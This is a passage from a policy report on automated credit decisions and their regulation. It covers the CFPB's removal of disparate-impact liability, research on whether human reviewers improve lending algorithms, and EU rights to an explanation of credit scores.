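The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no such theory behind their design or use.

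Suppose a bank refuses to lend to anyone who has changed jobs in the last six months. If a manager wrote that rule from experience, it isn't a model under the guidance, because it is deterministic and has no statistical theory behind it. Even if the rule turned away 5,000 people a year, the guidance wouldn't call for the bank to test whether they are worse risks than the people it accepts.

If analysts had instead derived the six-month limit from past defaults, it would rest on a statistical theory and the exclusion would no longer clearly apply. The bank could still argue that a yes-or-no rule doesn't produce an estimate. Oddly, the definition makes it easier for a rule to fall outside the guidance when the bank has less evidence for it.

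The next table applies three laws to parts of one invented lending system, assuming that no person takes a real part in the decision.

| Part of the system | US model-risk guidance | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-out rule based on a manager's experience | Outside | Outside, if it stands alone | Covered |
| Scorecard fitted to past loans | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
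| Language model that judges bank statements | Outside | Covered, if it assesses creditworthiness | Covered |

Under the AI Act's introduction, software that only carries out rules defined by people does not count as AI. Whether the scorecard counts is slightly uncertain, because the Commission's guidelines leave some simple statistical methods outside the definition.

### The end of the effects test

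Until July 2026, the federal Regulation B could also apply to the job-change rule through disparate impact, which it had recognised since 1977 under the name "effects test". The regulation puts into effect the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which banned credit discrimination based on sex or marital status. Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976.

Suppose the job-change rule refuses 12% of women and 6% of men. Under the effects test, a court could find this unlawful even if nobody at the bank meant to disadvantage women. To keep the rule, the bank needed a legitimate business reason for it. The bank could still lose if another rule, such as a three-month limit, would have served that purpose just as well with a smaller gap between women and men.

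The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, removed the test effective 21 July 2026. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) also deleted a comment that neutral factors in credit-scoring systems could be challenged under the test. A lender still breaks the law if it intentionally disadvantages a group by using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or sex.

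The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The Supreme Court has relied heavily on phrases about effects when allowing disparate-impact claims under other laws, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. The agency says its predecessors relied only on reports by congressional committees, which are not law. It also fears that lenders might take race into account to avoid unequal results, or give up useful new methods because they can't predict the effects on each group.

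Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress wrote the credit law soon afterwards with that case in mind. A 1976 Senate report says courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices. The law also makes punitive damages depend partly on whether a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that this provision could refer to degrees of intent.

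A 2015 Supreme Court decision helps both sides. It called language about effects centrally important, but it allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act on property loans that has no such language. The CFPB attributes this to closely connected provisions that do show a concern with effects, and says the credit law has no such provisions. Two federal appeals courts have accepted the effects test for credit, though with little analysis of the text. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law.

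The practical objection is stronger for automated lending than for lending by people, because a model can pick up an unequal and unnecessary rule from old data without anyone intending it, and so may leave no evidence of intent. A biased loan officer may leave such evidence in an email or a pattern of inconsistent decisions. The CFPB conceded that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit, and said it lacked the data to quantify lenders' savings, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

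### The lawsuits

Two advocacy groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington on 27 May 2026 to challenge the revised ECOA rule. The companies help lenders find bias in credit models, according to *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) on the lawyers' blog Consumer Finance Monitor, so they have a commercial interest as well as a legal argument. The plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule during the case, and it took effect as planned. The blog reports that the last written argument is due on 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the CFPB may well win there.

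The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They also challenge new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and the narrowing of a ban on discouraging people from applying.

The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, although the housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on them. The center represents the plaintiffs in the second lawsuit.

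### States go in different directions

For other loans, a borrower's protection now depends largely on state law. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). California's legislature has passed a bill to step up enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

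California also has rules on automated decisions, which its privacy agency completed in 2025. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use software to replace human judgment in significant decisions must give notice and, in many cases, let people opt out. To fall outside these rules, a business needs a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The business must also assess the system's risks. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial-privacy and credit-reporting laws already cover, so the rules apply to less of ordinary bank lending than their wording suggests.

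Colorado has shifted its legal duties from AI systems as a whole towards individual decisions. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law, SB 26-189, applies to decisions on lending, jobs, housing and other important matters, and requires notice, an explanation, a chance to correct data and meaningful human review.

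The Colorado law covers software that "materially influences" a decision, so a lender can't avoid it just by having an employee sign off on each refusal. In that respect it is broader than Article 22. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

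### Who would question a new threshold?

The lender in the first example lowered its threshold for default risk from 10% to 5.3% when its borrowing costs rose. In the EU, each person it now refuses can ask for human intervention, but the reviewer may apply the new threshold and refuse again. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, the lender's staff must be able to override a refusal, but the Act gives them no say in where the threshold is set. In the US, experts who follow the model-risk guidance would find the scores as accurate as before.

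Under the effects test, a US lender could have had to defend the threshold itself, but only if the change harmed a protected group more than others. The Fair Housing Act still allows that challenge for mortgages, but for personal loans, whether it is available now depends on the state where the borrower lives.

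## Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

Human reviewers change outcomes, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Most of the good evidence comes from lending, because repayments eventually show whether a lender was right to approve a loan. Reviewers can affect only the cases that reach them, and only as far as the institution's rules allow.

### What reviewers get to decide

In the German banks that HIIG studied, counter staff advise customers and help them with applications. They can see the credit score but can't change a green or red result. Risk analysts decide the yellow cases. One credit-risk expert told the researchers that "at the end of the day, it's humans who make the decision", but that is true only of the yellow cases.

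Staff sometimes bypass the standard process. One adviser assumed the bank couldn't offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told them to process the application manually. Software can misjudge such applicants because their drop in income is temporary.

HIIG also found that neither the people involved nor the institutions had a complete overview of the process. Some employees didn't know whether their bank's system followed fixed rules or used AI. HIIG warns that staff in this position may accept the system's recommendations uncritically or question them too much. For example, an analyst who doesn't know that the score already reflects a missed payment may count that payment against the applicant again.

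Moderators on large platforms handle far more cases. TikTok's entries in the EU's database for the second half of 2025 include about 15 million decisions that it did not mark as fully automated. If it still had the 5,827 EU moderators it reported in 2023, each took part in about 20 of these decisions per working day. They must also have reviewed many posts that they left online, which the database omits, so these figures don't show how long they had for each post. In *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025), Ben Green, a professor at this US public policy school, gives the example of people who review bans on Gmail accounts. He says they have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging such bans.

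Police officers who check face matches see few of them, and hardly any are wrong. The Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, fewer than six a day, and ten were false. An officer who handled 50 alerts had about a 21% chance of seeing a false one, so most officers get little practice in spotting them. In the Western Australian trial, officers compared the pictures on the screen but still approached someone after each of the nine false alerts. The comparison may have prevented other approaches, but the police did not count those.

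### Catching errors without adding new ones

Suppose software makes recommendations on 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches half the errors corrects 25. If the reviewer also overturns 1% of the 950 correct recommendations, this adds about ten errors, and the total falls from 50 to about 35. If the reviewer overturns 5% of the correct ones, the total rises to about 73.

In general, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of the right ones that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors if

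e × c > (1 − e) × s.

With the numbers above, the reviewer does more harm than good once s exceeds 2.6%. Better software makes the reviewer's job harder. If it gets only 10 of the 1,000 applications wrong, the limit for the same reviewer falls to 0.5%. (This treats all errors as equally costly. A lender that loses more on a default than it gains on a good loan would weight them differently.)

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers c. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, raises s. A reviewer can show both, for example by trusting the software on routine cases and overruling it on complicated ones where it does better than the reviewer.

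Automation bias is much older than modern AI and is well documented in aviation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, stress that it has several interacting causes, including the system's design, the reviewer's motivation and the organisation of the work. The AI Act makes the supplier responsible for making reviewers aware of the bias, but the institution that uses the system sets their workload. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the bias is hard to prove, because someone has to know what the right decision would have been. If an analyst agrees with the software and refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

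### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment, because they know how every applicant behaved. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment, run for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to act as applicants. Each received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. For a parallel hiring experiment, the applicants also added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes.

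The researchers trained two kinds of recommendation system on these results. One used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The other, which they called fair, left out gender and nationality.

Then 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from the fair system and a third had advice from the discriminatory one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. They paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

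Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. They also followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. The table shows how much the bankers' chosen applicants repaid on a loan of 100 points, and how much the recommended applicants would have repaid.

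| Bankers' advice | Repaid by the applicants they chose | Repaid by the recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Fair system | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Discriminatory system | 109.8 | 119.8 |

The average applicant repaid 108 points, so the bankers, with or without advice, did about as well as if they had chosen at random. The table may exaggerate the systems' advantage, because the researchers did not test the systems on a separate group of people.

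Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in a paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored most of the advice, but its bias still affected their decisions. Without advice, they somewhat favoured women as a group, though the bankers among them did not. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory system also led them to favour Germans over Italians.

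A small influence can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose professionals judge 1,000 pairs, each with a woman and an equally good man, and without advice would choose the woman 520 times. If advice that favours men switches 50 of those choices to the man, they choose the woman 470 times, even though they ignored the advice in most cases.

The professionals' own preferences for one gender or nationality influenced their choices equally with and without a system. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they represented their employer's interests and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted feedback, which the experiment didn't provide, on how their decisions had turned out and when to override a recommendation.

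### What the reviewer knows and the software doesn't

In that experiment, the professionals saw the same facts as the software and couldn't talk to the applicants. Outside the laboratory, a reviewer may know something that isn't in the data. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that background information about the patient improved radiologists' performance on average, but AI predictions did not.

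*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested the value of a lender's own knowledge of its customers. The lenders were companies that let their business customers pay later. They used credit scores and recommended credit limits from a US service, Credit2B, and many had internal rules against departing far from them. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 companies received a slider to raise or lower a customer's recommended limit. Credit2B told them to use it if they had their own information about the customer. The other companies saw only the fixed recommendation, though some could still depart from it with a manager's approval.

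Companies with the slider departed further from the recommendations. Over the next two months, the share of credit that their customers paid late fell by 13% more than at the other companies. The improvement came from customers that were privately owned and had no social media accounts, about which the software had little information. For customers that were publicly listed or on social media, the slider made no detectable difference.

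One supplier, for example, knew and recorded in its notes that a customer had promised to pay in the end because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start. However, two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and companies that regularly deliver goods to a customer may know more about it than a bank would. Anna Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese lender that had tried three ways of making loans to small businesses. Loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates kept the AI system from charging risky borrowers higher rates. The AI system now assesses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and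 for how long. An officer chosen at random talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

The economists analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI system had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI system's recommendations. But for about 43% of the loans, the officer's changes reduced profit. Officers did better when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether a borrower's son would help to repay the loan.

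This study was not an experiment, so the economists estimated what the AI system's choices would have earned. They assumed that the lender would have lent the money from the loans the system wanted to refuse to other people at the average interest rate, and that those people would have defaulted as often as the applicants they replaced. If the system was right that the applicants it wanted to refuse were riskier than average, this assumption underestimates its profit. The estimated average gain is therefore less certain than the finding that officers did better in some circumstances than in others.

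Written applications may also be telling reviewers less about borrowers than they used to. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a page of research summaries by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, describes an experiment in which 59 professionals assessed 1,000 applications for small loans. The researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model to write their applications. When the share was 15% to 30%, the reviewers approved more of the good borrowers without an increase in defaults. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded alike, the reviewers put in less effort and the results got worse. Interviews may still reveal what well-written applications no longer do, but they take much more time.

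### What the reviewer gains from a decision

Even a reviewer with good information may have reasons to use it badly. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned car-loan applications to either software or a human underwriter. The sample contained 140,000 applications, according to an earlier working paper (Jansen et al., 2020). The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The second figure is a relative difference, so if 10% of the underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the software's would have.

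Software and underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones, while the software's results stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues explain that underwriters had an incentive to offer too low a rate to win the customer. The lender bears the cost of that low rate later.

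Jansen and colleagues compared people with software, but they didn't compare software alone with software plus a reviewer. Their results are strong evidence against replacing a good model with underwriters who have such incentives, but don't show whether the same underwriters could have improved the model's decisions by checking a few.

The Chinese data come closer to answering that. The next table gives the estimated effect of each circumstance on an officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. The average contribution was only 0.21 points.

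| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| The officer wrote long notes | +0.37 |
| The notes mentioned family support | +0.46 |
| The officer and the borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| The officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| The borrower had loans elsewhere | −1.47 |
| The officer decided during a peak hour | −0.23 |
| The officer decided just before or after a holiday | −0.38 |

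The lender had installed a large screen that showed each officer's progress, so everyone could see who was falling behind. Officers who were behind had a reason to approve weak applications. In July 2024 the lender began to evaluate officers on both the number of loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted, with equal weight on each. After that, hometown ties no longer had a clear effect, and information about a borrower's family or business prospects helped more. But pressure from colleagues' progress, algorithm aversion and fatigue all did more harm than before. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI system once their pay depended more on loan quality.

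This evidence for algorithm aversion is indirect. Aversion is inferred from an officer's request for documents that the AI system has already processed, but an officer may also request them because an application looks suspicious.

### Time and visible reasons

Fatigue may explain why officers added less value during the busiest hours. The difference of 0.23 points is slightly larger than their average contribution, so a lender could lose the whole benefit of human review by giving its officers too many cases at once. A more accurate system does not solve this problem if the lender responds by giving each officer more cases.

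A reviewer with little time needs a way to choose which recommendations to question. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on this problem, using loan applications. The reviewers first made their own decision, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final one. The researchers varied how much information the reviewers had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than those the reviewers or the algorithm made alone.

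When reviewers disagreed with the algorithm mattered more than how often. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, so reviewers usually did best to follow it. The gains came from the few cases where they corrected a mistake, and too much disagreement made decisions worse, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Reviewers were better at judging when to disagree if the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusal while most of the factors it highlights count in the applicant's favour.

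According to Lu's summary, showing reviewers the algorithm's reasons made the combination of reviewer and algorithm more valuable when reviewers had plenty of information about the applicant, but less valuable when they had little. A reviewer with few facts can't easily check whether a reason makes sense. In a related experiment by Lu and Yingjie Zhang, reviewers reduced defaults below the algorithm's level only when they had both extensive information and the algorithm's explanations.

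The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also saw reasons, given as a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, but did no better than those without advice. They had only six facts about each applicant, so their results are consistent with Lu's finding about limited information. They may also have lacked practice in predicting how much a stranger would pay back in a game.

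### Better for whom?

The studies also disagree because they measure different things. Gaudeul and colleagues' discriminatory system picked applicants who repaid more than those the fair system picked. A bank would therefore prefer the discriminatory system if it looked only at repayments, and the fair one if it looked at equal treatment. A reviewer who overruled either system might improve one result and worsen the other.

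Costello and colleagues found a similar trade-off. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider gave more credit and had more trouble with late payment. But the companies with the slider had a 68% larger increase in orders overall. An increase this large over such a short period needs confirmation, and the order data did not distinguish between customers. Still, a sales manager might be happy with decisions that a credit manager would consider mistakes.

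At the Chinese lender, the average credit limit set by officers was 27% higher than the AI system recommended, but the average profit was only about 9% higher. The officers therefore earned less per yuan of credit, which matters if the lender has limited money to lend. They also charged an average interest rate of 14.5%, compared with the 18.2% the AI system recommended. The lower rate was better for borrowers, but it counts as a loss when the outcome is measured by profit.

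Wang and colleagues counted correct approvals and correct refusals. According to Lu, human review reduced the number of good applicants who were refused, without significantly increasing risky approvals.

### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known case against relying on reviewers. Green argues that people can't reliably do what oversight policies expect of them, so the policies give agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software supplier can avoid responsibility because a person was supposed to catch the error.

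The lending experiments support the first part of this argument only under some conditions. Reviewers in the study by Wang and colleagues improved on a good algorithm, while those in the Joint Research Centre's study passed on the bias of the algorithm they used. Both arrangements would satisfy a law that merely requires a person to take part.

A person's involvement can make automated advice more persuasive, as a field experiment at a large German savings bank showed. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), software produced advice on investing in personal loans, and the bank's advisers had the final say. The advisers changed the advice, but its average quality stayed about the same. Customers were more likely to follow advice from a banker working with AI than advice from AI alone, especially on risky investments. A follow-up online experiment suggested that this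 was because people felt more comfortable with a human involved, not because they expected better advice.

The extra trust benefited customers in this case because the advice was good, but it would presumably have hurt them if the advice had been bad. The experiment concerned customers rather than public agencies, so it supports Green's argument only by analogy.

*Better together*, an article on fairness in the EU's AI Act, sets out three reasons that defenders of human oversight give for keeping it. A reviewer may correct errors, can be held to account when software cannot, and can consider individual circumstances. The case of the parents on leave illustrates the third reason. The second is weaker if the reviewer has little power. An analyst who has to rush each application and can't change the rules may take the blame for a policy that senior managers wrote.

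Others respond to Green by demanding more of the reviewer's role. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective only if it has a real, positive impact on outcomes. But an institution can claim to meet this standard without measuring the impact. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore calls for continuous, rigorous checks of whether human control works, and warns that without these checks, human control could make things worse for the people affected.

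Green's proposal is closer to this than his criticism suggests. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and to provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The agency could then adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval. The evidence requirement would let an agency keep human reviewers if it had tested them in conditions like those of the job. The approval requirement suits a tax office better than a private lender, because no elected body normally approves a private lender's policy. Even for public bodies, approval doesn't guarantee compliance. The New Orleans police received face alerts despite the city's ordinance.

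### Reviewing cases is not reviewing the policy

Green's proposal calls for somebody to examine the system itself, which reviewers of individual cases rarely do. Take the bank that refuses 5,000 people a year because they recently changed jobs. Suppose its analysts review 500 of these refusals and approve 200. All 200 decisions may be right, but 4,800 people remain without a loan, and the bank still doesn't know whether its six-month limit makes sense. It won't know even if the 200 repay their loans, because the analysts chose the most promising applicants.

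To test the rule, the bank could approve 200 of the 5,000 at random, provided they pass its other checks. Suppose 12 of them, or 6%, default. With the earlier gain of 300 on a good loan and loss of 2,700 on a bad one, the bank earns 56,400 from the 188 who repay and loses 32,400 on the others, for a profit of 24,000. The rule then appears to exclude profitable customers. But the sample is small, so the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%, and at 10% the bank only breaks even. A careful bank would make more test loans before dropping the rule.

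Analysts usually can't run such a test, because they would need permission to lend to people the policy excludes and access to the results months later. But if they repeatedly override the same rule to approve people it would refuse, a manager can ask whether the rule is too strict. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise called for a shift from individual oversight to a system that monitors the combined results of people and AI.

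A high override rate can mean either a bad rule or poor decisions by analysts, so monitoring it needs care. At the Chinese lender, officers approved thousands of loans that the AI system would have refused, and Chen and colleagues had to compare profits loan by loan to see when these approvals had helped. The lender's managers could use that comparison to change the AI system's settings, the officers' workload or the way they pay officers, none of which an officer reviewing one application at a time can change.

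## Can people find out about a decision and have it reversed?

Many people can have a decision in their own case reversed, but some never learn that a decision was made, and few get the rule behind it changed. If a bank refuses someone a loan, police stop them because a camera mistook them for somebody else, or a social network closes their account, what they can do next depends on where they live.

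| Step | Borrower, US | Borrower, EU | Passer-by, England | Account holder, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written, within 30 days | Lender must disclose automated decisions | Signs near the cameras; an officer's approach after an alert | Statement of reasons |
| Reasons | Main factors | An explanation, on request | What the officer tells him | The rule and the facts |
| Correcting data | Dispute with the credit bureau | Request to the lender or bureau | Little to correct | Evidence sent with a complaint |
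| Human review | No general right | Usually, on request | An officer checks the alert before stopping him | Staff must supervise complaints |
| Outside body | Regulator or court | Regulator or court | Police complaints body, data regulator or court | Dispute body or court |

### What a US refusal letter leaves out

The woman in the scorecard example had 210 points, which was enough to qualify until the lender raised the cut-off to 220. In the US, the lender would have to send her a letter about the refusal, called an adverse-action notice. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender to give the specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

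The lender must name the main factors that counted against the applicant, not just write that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help. One accepted way to identify the main factors is to compare her points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Another is to compare them with the average for all applicants.

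| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| Share of card limits in use | 15 | 18 | 26 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Her debt payments are the biggest problem by the first method (9 points short), and her card use is the biggest by the second (11 points short). A careful lender would list both. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and under the commentary it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". So it can list card use in the letter without telling her that, if she had used less than 30% of her limits, she would have scored 225 points and got a loan.

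The lender also does not have to mention that it raised the cut-off. The same application would have succeeded a month earlier, but she would not learn that even from a fully accurate letter.

The lender must disclose the specific factor, such as a bankruptcy, that led to an automatic refusal, which makes knock-out rules easier to discover. If the score fell in an unclear band and an analyst then refused the loan, the lender's reasons must cover both the score and the analyst's assessment. But if people apply to several lenders through a third party and accept one lender's offer, the others don't have to notify them.

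Machine learning makes the duty to give reasons harder to fulfil, since a lender may not know which of several hundred inputs mattered most. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) stated that lenders had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were that complex. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the regulation itself still requires accurate reasons and contains no exception for complicated models.

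If a lender used a credit report in rejecting an applicant, it must tell her so and disclose any score it relied on. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, which the credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. A correction helps with her next application, but the lender doesn't have to reopen the old one. She can complain to a regulator or sue if the lender broke the law. If her data is correct and the lender's cut-off is lawful, she has no further way to challenge the decision.

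### The right to an explanation in the EU

An Austrian woman known as CK lost a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the bureau gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the bureau had not given her a sufficient explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the bureau had done enough, although the bureau had told her nothing more.

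In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. Even if its system is complicated, the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how.

Giving the person a formula is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The judges suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The woman with 210 points would then learn that she needed to use less than 30% of her card limits.

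CK may still find it hard to check whether the explanation is true. A court-appointed expert in Vienna wanted the bureau to give CK the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year, so that she could test its explanation. The judges did not grant her all of this. If a company objects that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. That is a reasonable compromise if the regulator has the staff and skill to test a scoring model. Otherwise she has to trust the bureau, whose earlier explanation didn't match the score that lost her the contract.

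### Seven years after a refused loan

The woman in the SCHUFA case, whose complaint led the EU's judges to treat some credit scores as decisions, waited even longer. She asked for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that SCHUFA scored her at 85.96%, which it classed as a "significantly increased to high risk", although her file recorded no payment problems. The lender used a scorecard that SCHUFA had built for that loan product, whose customers tend to be riskier.

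In late 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had to explain how it had arrived at a particular woman's score, not just describe its method in general terms, according to IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), a chamber of commerce bulletin. SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence and say how changes to her data would alter the score, but it may keep the formula secret. The court ordered the state's data protection commissioner, who had sided with SCHUFA in 2020, to act, but let him choose the measures.

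More than seven years after the refusal, she had won a better explanation. The ruling could still be appealed, and it did not require the bank to reconsider the loan.

In April 2025 SCHUFA also announced a new score that people can work out themselves by adding up points for 12 published criteria, down from more than 250 possible factors. The long dispute probably contributed to this, though SCHUFA may also have wanted to repair its reputation. Applicants can't tell from the published points what cut-off a bank uses.

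### A welcome and a refusal within a minute

Regulators have begun to enforce these rules too. In October 2023 an Austrian man applied online for electricity and gas through a service company. Within one minute he received an email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The supplier told him to direct questions to the credit bureau, KSV1870, which later argued that the supplier alone had made the decision.

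The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, concluded that no person could have checked the application, made the decision and written the message in that time. It held that KSV1870's score was itself an unlawful automated decision, but rejected the same complaint against the supplier, which received up to 10,000 applications a month. According to the lawyers' blog datenschutz notizen, the authority accepted the supplier's automation as necessary for making the contract. Both companies had failed to tell the man enough about the automation.

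Complaining helped him a little. KSV1870 treated his threat to sue over wrong data as a request to correct it, had someone check his score, and improved it. The supplier offered him a contract on other terms, but nearly three months had passed and he had already signed a more expensive one elsewhere.

The authority also banned KSV1870 from calculating scores about him for automated decisions without his consent. The ban covers only his data. The privacy group noyb (2025), which represented him, said that the decision was not final and that it expected the companies to appeal.

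HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, reports a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. The company had not explained the refusals when the customers asked. It accepted the fine and made considerable efforts to improve how it answers such requests, which helps later customers understand a refusal. The commissioner did not report any change to the rule behind the refusals.

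### When a complaint reaches everyone's data

Courts have made it harder to challenge scoring in general. A man in Austria wanted a bureau to explain a score that a mail-order company had requested in April 2019. A lower court ruled for him because a bad score could lead the company's software to refuse payment by invoice or in instalments. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the country's highest administrative court, overturned the ruling because nobody had established that the software had made such a decision about him.

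The ruling follows the wording of the law, but customers may have to prove that a decision was made, even though nobody told them about it, before they can obtain the explanation. Someone who sees only "pay now" at an online checkout may not know that the shop offers other customers an invoice. The Munich Higher Regional Court took a similar view in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (OLG München, 2025), finding no right to an injunction against scoring unless the claimant shows a decision based largely on the score.

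Pooling many people's records can reveal what one person would miss. noyb coordinated requests by 2,440 people for their files at CRIF, another credit bureau. The files showed that CRIF had sent out more than 28,000 scores, an average of over 11 per person.

A challenge to the data's source has gone further than the complaints about explanations. CRIF had obtained people's details from address publishers, which collect them for advertising. noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Austria's Supreme Court found this unlawful in several lawsuits. noyb had started its own injunction against CRIF in June 2026 and is preparing a class action, in which it hopes for about €500 per person. noyb is a party to the dispute, so its forecast is naturally optimistic. But the court's reasoning applies to everyone whose address CRIF obtained this way, including people who have never asked for their file.

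### Stopped by mistake

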